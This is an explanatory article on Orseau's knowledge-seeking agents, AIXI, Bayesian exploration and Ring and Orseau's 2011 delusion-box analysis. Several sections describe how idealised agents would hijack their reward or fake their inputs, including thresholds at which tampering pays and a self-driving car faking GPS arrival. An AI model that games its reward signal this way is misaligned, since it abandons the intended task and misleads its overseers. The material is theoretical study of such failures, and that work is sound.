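# Knowledge-seeking agents: maximising information gain instead of reward, and whether that is safer

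## Reward-maximising agents, AIXI and curiosity before 2011

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealised learning system whose only goal is to find out as much as it can about its environment. Unlike an ordinary learning agent, which tries to collect reward, it receives none. Laurent Orseau, a computer scientist then at AgroParisTech in Paris, defined the first such agent in 2011. The hope that it might be safer rests on an argument Orseau gave in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. A reward-seeking agent can fake its reward by interfering with whatever delivers it, but a knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing by planting data in its own inputs, because it already knows what it planted. This argument does not settle how such an agent would treat the people around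 it.

Orseau took most of his mathematical framework from the theory of reward-maximising agents, especially AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

### The agent and its environment

The theory models learning as a series of steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the environment returns a percept. For a reward maximiser, the percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the agent's latest action.

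This set-up is very permissive. In *AIXIJS*, an Australian National University thesis with a working software implementation of these agents, Aslanides (2016) stresses that the next percept may depend on the whole history and that the agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. The set-up also places the agent outside the world it acts on, a simplification that Orseau and Mark Ring later dropped.

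A Bayesian agent does not know which environment it faces, so it keeps a list of candidate environments and gives each a weight, the probability that it is the true one. The weights are called the prior before any evidence and the posterior afterwards. The weighted average of the candidates' predictions is the mixture prediction, written ξ. After each percept, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the percept and dividing by the probability the mixture gave it.

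Suppose an agent can press a button that controls a lamp, and it considers two hypotheses equally likely. If the lamp is sound, a press always lights it, and if it is faulty, a press lights it with probability 1/2. The agent's mixture of the two hypotheses gives a probability of 3/4 that a press will light the lamp. If the lamp lights, the weight on "sound" rises from 1/2 to (1/2 × 1) ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. If it stays dark, the weight on "sound" falls to zero and stays there.

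To rank policies the agent needs a measure of how good a future is. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h of t − 1 steps, is the discounted reward it can expect from then on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here r_k is the reward at step k, and the discount γ_k sets how much that reward counts. Dividing by Γ_t keeps values between 0 and 1. The discount also sets the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps beyond which rewards hardly affect its choice.

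Since the agent doesn't know the true environment, it maximises value in the mixture. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating between actions it could take and percepts that might follow, up to some depth. It then works backwards from the ends of the branches, averaging over possible percepts using the mixture's probabilities and choosing the action with the highest value at each of its own turns. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

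The weights change along each branch of the tree, so the calculation includes what the agent would have learned by each point. An experiment that gives up reward now can therefore have the highest expected total reward, if its result would lead to better choices later. For this reason, researchers normally assumed that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between exploring and exploiting what they already know, as Lattimore and Hutter remark in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

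### AIXI

AIXI is this scheme with every environment that some program can simulate as a candidate. Hutter (2000) combined the theory of rational choice with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which supplies the prior. Each environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the philosophical roots of the prior to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

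No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Hutter called this the model's major drawback and proposed a cut-down version, limited to programs of length l and running time t, whose computation time is of the order t × 2^l. A team that included Hutter later built a rougher approximation, which learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. AIXI itself serves as a standard of comparison. In *AIXIjs*, the website that accompanies the thesis, Aslanides asks roughly what rational behaviour would be, on minimal assumptions, if computation were unlimited, and AIXI is an answer to that question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Orseau, still takes this "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

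### Stopping too early

In 2000, Hutter gave what he called strong arguments that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment. "Optimally" needs a careful definition, because an agent that starts out ignorant cannot do as well as one that knows everything from the first step. The usual requirement is asymptotic optimality, which is defined using the gap at each step between the value of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from that point. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment being considered, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

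Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, and that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments can. In Aslanides's version of the theorem, there is an environment in which, from some step onwards, the agent's value stays exactly 1/2 below the best available. According to Lattimore and Hutter, AIXI fails because it eventually stops exploring.

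Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. An agent has a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and an uncertain one, which gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening. It spreads the other half over the steps i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) on each, so early switches are more likely than late ones. Reward at each step counts 0.9 times as much as reward at the step before.

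Playing safe for ever has a value of 0.5, while trying the doubtful action once, at step 0, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875. There is a 1/4 chance that the action already gives a reward of 1, and if it fails the agent goes back to the safe action with a value of 0.45. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its posterior that the switch never comes is 102/103, and a further attempt is worth at most about 0.455, less than the sure 0.5. The agent then plays safe from that point on, which produces no evidence that could change this choice. If the switch comes after its last attempt, the agent keeps getting 1/2 at every step for ever, although the doubtful action would now give 1.

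Such an agent never miscalculates. Aslanides notes that AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will earn. It remains ignorant about the actions it no longer takes, so the prior determines what it believes about them. A passive learner, which only watches a sequence and predicts it, recovers from a poor prior of this kind as data come in, but an agent that acts may never collect the data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates that some priors give weight to every computable environment and still keep AIXI following an arbitrary policy forever, as long as that policy earns a little reward.

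Lattimore and Hutter found that the difficulty reaches beyond Bayesian agents. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. An agent that is strongly optimal in this world must eventually stop taking long runs of "down". Another computable world looks identical in everything the agent will ever see, but there a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. In that world the agent stays at least 1/4 below the best available value. So no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount. Agents that explore at random moments can escape this argument, and Cohen and colleagues describe one, Inq, that does so when the discount is geometric, as in the example above.

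The standard may not be worth meeting. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no other action there would be better. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's decision to stop exploring can be reasonable, because in a dangerous world further exploration may not justify the risk. Orseau's theorem therefore proves that AIXI lacks a property its inventor had expected it to have, but is weaker evidence that AIXI behaves badly. The result is still discouraging for a designer who wants an agent to learn its world thoroughly, because maximising reward justifies only a limited amount of exploration.

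### Who supplies the reward

AIXI's other problem is the reward itself. Orseau (2011), who introduced the knowledge-seeking agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objects that a "teacher" must define and hand out the rewards, so AIXI is not fully autonomous. Somebody has to press a button or write a scoring program, and in any real machine the reward signal then travels through wires and memory that are part of the world the agent acts on.

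The agent maximises the reward signal it receives. Suppose some sequence of actions would give it control of the button or the wire. If the mixture predicts high enough reward from that sequence, expectimax selects it, whether or not it accomplishes the intended task. Obtaining high reward by controlling the signal instead of doing the task is called wireheading, a reference to experiments in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate the reward circuitry of their own brains.

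Aslanides simulated the effect with a Bayesian reward maximiser in a small grid maze. One tile dispenses reward, and another lets the agent modify itself so that every later percept carries the maximum reward. The agent looks six steps ahead. It searches for the dispenser until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then heads straight for that tile. Afterwards it has no reason to prefer any action to another. Because Aslanides built the tile into the maze, the run illustrates what the definition of a reward maximiser implies, but not how readily a learner would discover such an opening unaided.

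*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI's expected fate as an "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". It cites a paper by Ring and Orseau that gave four kinds of agent a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own inputs. That paper also dates from 2011 and is part of the knowledge-seeking agent's history.

Orseau's proposal addresses both complaints with one change, making learning the agent's goal. Exploring then no longer conflicts with exploiting (Orseau told MIRI that "exploration is exploitation"), and the agent needs no teacher.

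### Measuring what an agent learns

A goal of this kind needs a number to maximise, and information theory offers several. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For probabilities p(x) it is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and 1,024 equally likely ones have 10 bits. A 90–10 split has only 0.47 bits, and certainty has none.

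Information gain is the fall in the entropy of the agent's weights on environments when a percept arrives. If we change the lamp example so that the faulty lamp never lights, one press shows which of the two hypotheses is true. The entropy drops from 1 bit to zero whatever the result, so the press yields 1 bit of information. Further presses yield none because the entropy is already zero.

In the original example the faulty lamp lights half the time, so the press is a weaker test. Darkness, which has probability 1/4, shows that the lamp is faulty and yields the full bit. Light moves the weights to 2/3 and 1/3, which have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so it yields only 0.08 bits. The expected information gain is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.08, or about 0.31 bits. The expected gain can never be negative, but a single percept can leave an agent less certain than before, for instance by undermining a hypothesis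 it had strongly favoured.

Expected information gain can also be written in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Aslanides derives that the expected information gain from an action equals the KL divergence between each candidate environment's prediction and the mixture's, averaged over the candidates by weight. For the original lamp, the divergences are 0.42 bits for "sound" and 0.21 bits for "faulty", and their average is again 0.31 bits.

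This form shows that an action is informative when the candidates assign different probabilities to its outcomes. If they all assign the same probabilities to a coin toss, the expected gain is zero even though the outcome is uncertain.

### Artificial curiosity

Rewarding a machine for learning was already an old idea in 2011. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, published two versions of it in 1991. In one, a neural network learned to predict the effects of actions, and the system that chose the actions earned reward when the prediction failed, which drove it towards whatever the network could not yet predict. This works poorly where the world is random, because the errors never go away, so Schmidhuber's other design rewarded improvement in the predictions. Such a system would soon stop earning reward from a screen of white noise, because watching it doesn't make the next frame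 easier to predict.

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber brought information theory into this line of work in 1995. Their agent acted in a simulated world with finitely many states and estimated how likely each state was to follow each action. Its reward for each step was how much the step changed those estimates, and KL divergence was one of the measures they used. The agent applied Q-learning, a standard method for learning from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each state, using this information-based reward instead of an external one.

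These programs ran, but only in simple worlds. Orseau instead designed a more general agent that could not be run as code. His knowledge-seeking agent is meant for any computable environment, with no list of states and no assurance that it can return to an earlier one. It plans by expectimax, which weighs every course of action by how much the agent expects to learn over the whole of it, including from experiments that become possible only after long, uninformative preparation. Q-learning, by contrast, steers an agent towards places that have tended to be informative. Orseau places his agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It keeps AIXI's prior, use of Bayes' rule and planning method, but replaces the reward at each step with a utility that the agent computes from its own history and beliefs. It also shares AIXI's main practical defect, which is that no computer can run it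 exactly.

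## 2011: the first knowledge-seeking agent, for worlds without chance

Orseau presented the knowledge-seeking agent at a conference on algorithmic learning theory in 2011 and published a journal version in 2014. The agent is meant for deterministic environments, in which the same sequence of actions always produces the same percepts. The agent is therefore uncertain only about which environment it faces, so its knowledge can be measured very simply by how improbable its history was according to its own prior.

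### A utility in place of the reward

Expectimax adds up numbers along the branches of a tree, and it works the same way wherever those numbers come from. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use this fact to define a general agent that includes AIXI as a special case. The designer supplies a prior ρ over environments and a utility function u, which gives a number for every possible history. The designer also supplies a horizon function w(t, k), which sets how much the utility at step k counts for an agent choosing at step t. The value of a history h is then

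$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),$$

where |h| is the length of the history, a is an action and o is the observation that follows it. The first term is the weighted utility of the history itself. The second is the value of the best next action, averaged over the observations it might bring.

If u(h) is the latest reward in the history, the agent is a reward maximiser. The utility function u can also be any other function of the history, which the agent can compute from its own records without needing a reward from outside.

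### The Square and Shannon utilities

Let ξ(h) be the mixture probability of a history, meaning the probability, according to the prior, that the actions in h would produce the percepts in h. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives Orseau's two utilities as

$$u_{\text{Square}}(h)=-\xi(h),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2 \xi(h).$$

Both rise as the history becomes less probable. Their names make sense once we take expectations. An agent comparing plans does not know which history each plan will produce, so it averages the utility over all the possible ones, weighting each by its probability ξ(h):

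$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{Square}}]=-\sum_h \xi(h)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[u_{\text{Shannon}}]=-\sum_h \xi(h)\log_2\xi(h).$$

The Square agent therefore minimises a sum of squares. The Shannon agent maximises entropy, the quantity on which Claude Shannon based information theory, so researchers also call it the entropy-seeking agent.

The two scales differ over a long run of discoveries. Each time the probability of the history halves, the Shannon utility rises by one bit, however many halvings came before. The Square utility rises by 0.5 at the first halving, 0.25 at the second and 0.125 at the third, and it can never exceed zero.

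### Why an improbable percept is informative

A deterministic environment gives every percept a probability of either 1 or 0. When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule gives zero weight to every candidate that predicted something else, and the others keep their relative weights. So ξ(h) is the total prior weight of the candidates consistent with the history. Ring and Orseau describe minimising it as "discarding as many inconsistent environments as possible". A percept with mixture probability 1/10 eliminates nine-tenths of the remaining weight, while a percept that was certain eliminates nothing.

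The mixture's uncertainty comes only from differences between the surviving candidates' predictions. If it gives a percept a probability strictly between 0 and 1, at least two candidates predict differently, and observing the result will eliminate at least one of them.

For example, an agent might have four equally likely candidate environments and two available tests. In the even test, two candidates predict a green light and the other two predict red. In the uneven test, one candidate predicts green and the other three predict red.

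- Even test: each colour has probability 1/2. The expected Shannon utility is 1 bit and the expected Square utility is −(1/4 + 1/4) = −0.5.
- Uneven test: the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4. The expected Shannon utility is 0.81 bits and the expected Square utility is −(1/16 + 9/16) = −0.625.

Both agents choose the even test. Each Square value is minus the share of the original weight that the agent expects to remain after the test. The even test always leaves two candidates, and the uneven test leaves 2.5 on average.

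The Shannon values equal the expected information gain. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which environment is true. The even test always leaves 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. The uneven test leaves none if the light is green and 1.58 bits if it is red, an average of 1.19, so the expected gain is again 0.81. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy is equivalent to seeking information in all deterministic environments.

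The Square agent and the Shannon agent sometimes choose different tests. With eight equally likely candidates, a test that splits them four against four has a Shannon value of 1 bit and a Square value of −0.5. A test in which six candidates predict the same percept and the other two each predict a percept of their own has a Shannon value of 1.06 bits and a Square value of −0.59. The Shannon agent chooses the second test, which will probably rule out only two candidates but has a one in four chance of ruling out all but one. The Square agent chooses the first, which always rules out four. Both are reasonable ways to seek knowledge, so the phrase "as much knowledge as possible" does not fully determine what an agent does.

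The formulas also need a small repair before they work with AIXI's prior. Some programs stop producing output, which corresponds to a world that simply ends, so the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show how this can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. In their example there are two equally likely candidates and two actions:

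- Action α produces a 0 in one candidate and a 1 in the other, but in both it does so only with probability 0.1. Otherwise the world ends.
- Action β produces a 0 in both candidates with probability 0.5, and otherwise the world ends.

Only α can distinguish the candidates, but the entropy formula gives α 0.43 and β 0.5, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing about which candidate is true. Leike and Hutter avoid this by rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1. α is then worth 1 bit and β is worth 0.

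### Looking ahead

An agent that only considered its next percept would miss any discovery that takes preparation. Suppose a cabinet takes four steps to open, each with a percept the agent can already predict, and looking inside on the fifth reveals one of 1,024 equally likely contents. Elsewhere the agent could run a fresh 1-bit test at every step. If it plans five steps ahead, it opens the cabinet, because the contents give it 10 bits and five tests would give it only 5. If it plans only four steps ahead, it expects no information from the cabinet and runs the tests.

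Ring and Orseau give their knowledge-seeking agent an unusual horizon function, which is 1 at a fixed distance m into the future and 0 everywhere else. The agent therefore tries to maximise how much it will know m steps from now, regardless of the order in which it learns things.

In very simple worlds, this choice can keep the agent from ever running its last experiment. If that experiment takes a single step, running it now and running it at the next step lead to the same knowledge at distance m, so the two plans tie. Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions, so an agent whose list puts "wait" before "test" will wait, face the same tie at the next step and wait again, for ever. In a richer world a wasted step usually means missing some other discovery, and a horizon function that values early knowledge more highly removes the problem altogether. Still, the example shows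 that the utility function alone does not determine whether the agent learns.

### The theorem

Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. Leike and Hutter state the result for the Shannon agent in the class of all deterministic computable environments, where the value of the agent's policy converges to the best value achievable. AIXI, which maximises reward, is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

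The reason is that the agent can learn only a limited amount. The true environment μ always predicts the agent's percepts correctly, so the agent never eliminates it, and the probability the agent assigns to its history can never fall below μ's prior weight. With AIXI's prior that weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so the agent's Shannon utility can never exceed K(μ) bits. If the shortest program for a world is 1,000 bits long, the agent's percepts can give it at most 1,000 bits of surprise in total, however long it lives.

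Convergence can be seen in a simplified agent that repeatedly chooses the m-step plan with the highest entropy and carries it out in full. If the best plan has an entropy above some threshold, none of its outcomes is close to certain, so whichever one occurs uses up at least some minimum amount of the K(μ) bits. That can happen only finitely many times, so from some point on, every m-step plan has an entropy below the threshold.

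If the threshold is set low enough, every plan has one nearly certain outcome, and its other outcomes together are less probable than the prior weight of the true environment, μ. Since μ still has at least that much weight, the outcome μ predicts must be the nearly certain one. From then on, the agent correctly predicts the outcome of every available m-step plan. Unlike AIXI, it does so even for plans it never carries out.

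The guarantee defines optimality by the agent's own utility, so it doesn't ensure that the agent learns anything people want to know. It also sets no deadline, because the limit of K(μ) bits is uncomputable. As with reward-maximising agents, an agent that has wrecked its laboratory can still count as optimal if it does the best it can with what remains. The guarantee also holds only in worlds without chance. Orseau told MIRI that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, by Orseau et al., fixed this defect with a different utility.

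Leike and Hutter also worked out how far the agent is from being computable. For a finite horizon, there is a program that keeps revising its choice of action and eventually settles on a nearly optimal one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. They had already shown the same for AIXI, so by this measure, aiming for knowledge does not make the ideal agent harder to approximate.

### Exploration without a competing goal

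Orseau claims that exploration and exploitation become a single task. This is easiest to check in the earlier example of the safe action and the uncertain one, where the Bayesian reward maximiser stopped trying the uncertain action after enough failures.

A knowledge-seeking agent treats the payments as ordinary percepts. It can already predict the result of the safe action, so that action is worth 0 bits. After 100 failures in a row, the probability that the uncertain action pays at the next attempt is 1 in 10,404, and the attempt is worth about 0.0014 bits. Because this is still more than zero, the agent keeps trying the uncertain action until the switch comes.

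Once the uncertain action yields a reward of 1, however, the agent has learned everything about this small world and has no reason to prefer that action. Orseau's change removes the conflict between learning and collecting reward by dropping reward from the agent's goal.

Orseau told MIRI that this unites epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). For this agent, that is true by definition. The agent must still decide which experiments to run first, because it has limited time before its horizon. Opening the cabinet, for example, means giving up four other tests. Expectimax handles such choices with the same calculation it uses for everything else, so the agent needs no separate rule for when to explore.

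### No teacher, but still a designer

Orseau also claimed that the agent is completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to define its rewards. The agent does remove AIXI's dependence on a teacher. In the 2014 version, Orseau criticised that dependence a little more cautiously, writing that it "can be argued to be an incomplete definition" of a generally intelligent agent.

But somebody still has to choose the prior, and the prior affects what the agent counts as worth finding out. Call the four candidates of the earlier example A, B, C and D. The even test separates A and B from C and D, and the uneven test separates A from the rest. If we change the weights to 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/8 each for C and D, the two tests swap values. The first now has outcomes with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 and is worth 0.81 bits, while the second is worth 1 bit. Both agents now choose differently,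 although the world and the tests are the same.

AIXI's prior would produce weights in these proportions if A's program were one bit shorter than B's and two bits shorter than C's and D's. The prior depends only on program length, but it isn't neutral, because length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter therefore define the weights relative to a particular reference machine. A different machine can make A's program longer than D's.

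How much this matters depends on the world. For any two universal languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by at most a constant, and the convergence argument works for every prior that gives the true environment some weight. So if the agent can always go back and run the experiments it skipped, the prior mainly affects the order in which it learns, but when an experiment destroys something, that order can limit what the agent can ever learn.

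The choice of candidates has a more lasting effect. If every environment on the list is the same in some respect, the agent is certain about it and gains nothing by investigating, even if the real environment is different. AIXI's list largely avoids this problem because it includes every computable environment, but any version that could run on a real computer would need a much shorter list, which someone would have to choose.

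Even with the full list, the agent counts bits without weighing their importance. Suppose a printed table contains a million patternless decimal digits. The digits are fixed, so the world is still deterministic and the table is not noise. Each new digit the agent reads has a probability of about 1/10 and is worth about 3.3 bits. An experiment that decides between two theories of a disease is worth at most 1 bit if it has only two possible results. The table yields more information per step, so the agent prefers it until it has read every digit, unless the experiment would lead to larger discoveries within the agent's horizon.

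Ring and Orseau describe the tendency in general terms, saying that an agent with AIXI's prior tries to maximise the Kolmogorov complexity of what it knows about the environment, which is the length of the shortest program that reproduces that knowledge. Patternless digits are ideal for this. To get an agent that studies the disease first, a designer would have to restrict its percepts, its candidates or its prior, and would then be doing part of the teacher's job again.

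## 2011: the delusion box and the four agents tested against it

A carefully chosen utility function can still fail, because an agent may find an unwanted way to satisfy it. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward without hitting anything. Its designer hopes it will explore, but it can earn as much by turning in circles. An intelligent agent could take a more direct shortcut by making its inputs look right, since it will probably control much of its immediate surroundings, including the sensors and wires that carry those inputs. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent and argued that only the knowledge-seeking agent would not settle for manipulating its inputs.

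### How the box works

Ring and Orseau call any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs a delusion box. To model one, they split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, and the box sits between it and the agent. The agent's action also has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program d, which goes to the box. The inner environment responds with an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives only the output:

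$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the program passes every observation on unchanged. If the agent replaces it with a program that prints the same picture at every step, the agent can no longer see the world. The agent can also choose a program that alters only one part of the observation.

Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing outside reacts to the tampering. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability the argument requires. The argument concerns what the agent does if it finds the box. A reward maximiser may never discover it, because the agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, and AIXI can stop exploring too early.

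All four agents plan by expectimax and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

### Three agents that use the box

The reward maximiser can program the box to display a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. The plan to use the box is worth at least P, even if it earns nothing when there is no box. The plan to leave the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent gets r̄ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. Using the box is therefore better once

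$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\quad\text{that is, once}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent expects no reward from honest work, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.67 for an expected reward of 0.5 and to 0.91 for an expected reward of 0.9. Unless the agent expects the maximum reward from honest work, the threshold stays below 1, so a sufficiently confident agent will use the box.

Ring and Orseau's calculation favours honest work because it assumes a perfect reward wherever there is no box. If the agent instead expects r̄ from honest work whether or not the box exists, it only has to compare P with r̄, and the three thresholds fall to 0, 0.5 and 0.9.

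The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations satisfy some test, and each step of delay halves that value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this kind, in which a self-driving car stops driving after it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

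Suppose the real journey takes ten steps and a faked series of GPS readings takes three. The journey is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and the fake at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent prefers the fake once the probability P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128, which is less than 1%. If the fake saved only one step, the threshold would be 1/2, and if it saved none, the agent would have no reason to cheat by this argument.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. In a deterministic world, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight on candidate environments. If the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent may make about 1,000 errors before it predicts that environment perfectly. But if all the environments containing a box have a combined weight of 1/8, about three errors are enough to convince the agent that it has one. It can then program the box to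 produce a constant stream, which it predicts without further errors.

The reward maximiser has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe everything else. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, except that it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the world.

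### Why the knowledge-seeking agent stays out

The knowledge-seeking agent gains by making its history improbable, which in a deterministic world means eliminating candidate environments. In the example just given, the box can help it eliminate every environment that has no box, which reduces the remaining weight to 1/8, for a gain of 3 bits. The box can't reduce the weight further, because every environment with a box predicts the same output from a program the agent wrote itself. By observing the inner environment, the agent can reduce the weight towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for a gain of up to 1,000 bits. The box blocks those observations, so the agent doesn't use it.

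This is the argument for Ring and Orseau's Statement 4, which holds that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments for the other three agents are not complete proofs either. The inequalities for the reward maximiser and the goal-seeker are easy to check, but their weak point is the assumption that P becomes high enough.

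Statement 4 is weaker than it may seem, because "optimal" here refers to an agent that already knows its environment, even though its goal is to learn. The agent uses this knowledge only to predict the result of each action. Its utility still depends on the original prior, as though it had started out ignorant. It therefore takes the best route to a history that is improbable under that prior, and serves as a standard against which to measure an agent that has to learn.

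Ring and Orseau write only that they "expect" the learning agent to behave similarly, but in their discussion they state without qualification that it will avoid constant use of the box. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

Orseau's convergence theorem, described above, closes part of the gap. A deterministic world with a box is still a deterministic environment, so the value of the learning agent's policy there approaches the best achievable value, at least for the horizon functions the theorem covers. But the theorem concerns long-run value, so the agent could still use the box heavily early on, and could also use it later when doing so loses it little knowledge.

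The word "consistently" also allows occasional experiments. An agent that assigns a probability of 1/2 to the box's existence can gain a full bit of information by sending the box a program with an unmistakable output and observing the result. A knowledge-seeking agent would therefore try the box, probably with several programs, until it understood how the box worked.

The argument also applies only while the agent has something left to learn about the inner environment. Once it has nothing left to learn about a deterministic world, the box and the world both have zero value to it, and its tie-breaking rule decides what it does. Ring and Orseau's horizon function can produce such a tie even earlier, with one experiment still to run, so the agent could also be in the box while it postpones that experiment forever.

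Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds two conditions. The agent must not already be able to predict its environment, and the box's programs must not be able to generate all observations at random with equal probability. The second condition reflects the 2011 agent's tendency to seek out noise, which Orseau et al. later removed.

### Can knowledge be faked?

In the 2013 interview with MIRI, Orseau generalised the argument, saying that knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked. Orseau was "not 100% sure" but thought knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

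Information theory supports the first claim for an idealised agent. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) cite the data processing inequality, a standard result which implies that modifying a signal can never make it more informative. They were discussing a different kind of agent, but the inequality applies to any program the box might run on an observation.

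For example, suppose four equally likely candidate environments each predict a different colour. Seeing the colour gives the agent 2 bits. If the box leaves red unchanged and turns every other colour grey, the agent gains only 0.81 bits on average. The Square utility also falls, from −0.25 to −0.625.

The same reasoning applies to whole plans. For any plan that uses the box, there is another in which the agent leaves the box alone, works out in its own memory what the box would have shown, and sends the same ordinary actions to the world. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so it responds identically to both plans. The second plan gives the agent everything it would have learned about the inner environment from the first, plus whatever the box would have removed. So once an ideal agent knows how the box works, a deterministic program in the box cannot give it any further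 knowledge.

#### Filtering and selecting real data

A delusion box can also filter real data instead of inventing false data. Nobody seems to have published this as an objection to Ring and Orseau. The colour example answers the simplest version of this objection. A box that lets through only surprising results doesn't mislead an ideal agent, because the agent knows the rule and can draw the right conclusion when a result is withheld.

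Selecting which data reach the agent can help, though, if the world offers more than its senses can take in. For example, an agent in a hall with a thousand gauges might be able to read only one digit at each step. A device that picks the digit for it could greatly increase what it learns. Like a telescope, this device modifies the agent's inputs without deluding it, because everything it shows is true.

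The difficulty is that a knowledge-seeking agent would set such a device to show whatever it can predict least, as with the printed table of patternless digits. It would probably choose each gauge's erratic last digit over the steady leading digit that might tell the operators a boiler is about to burst. The agent would not be deceiving itself, but it could spend a very long time on true facts that matter to no one.

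#### Surprising oneself with a calculation

Limited computing power raises a more serious problem, which also seems to be unpublished. Suppose an agent programs the box to calculate the digits of π, starting from the trillionth, and to display one at each step. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from this because it has unlimited computing power and can already predict every digit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI, which also has unlimited computing power, as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it faces. Any agent that engineers build will have limited computing power.

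A real agent that hasn't worked out the digits can do no better than give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, so by its own estimate each one brings about 3.3 bits of surprise. Although the agent wrote the program that puts the digits into its inputs, it didn't know in advance what they would be.

The agent does learn the digits of π, but these are facts about arithmetic, and it was supposed to learn about its environment. An ideal agent is limited to K(μ) bits of surprise. A short program, however, can print digits forever, and an agent too weak to predict them will count each one as a discovery. It could end up spending all its time in the box, much like the reward maximiser.

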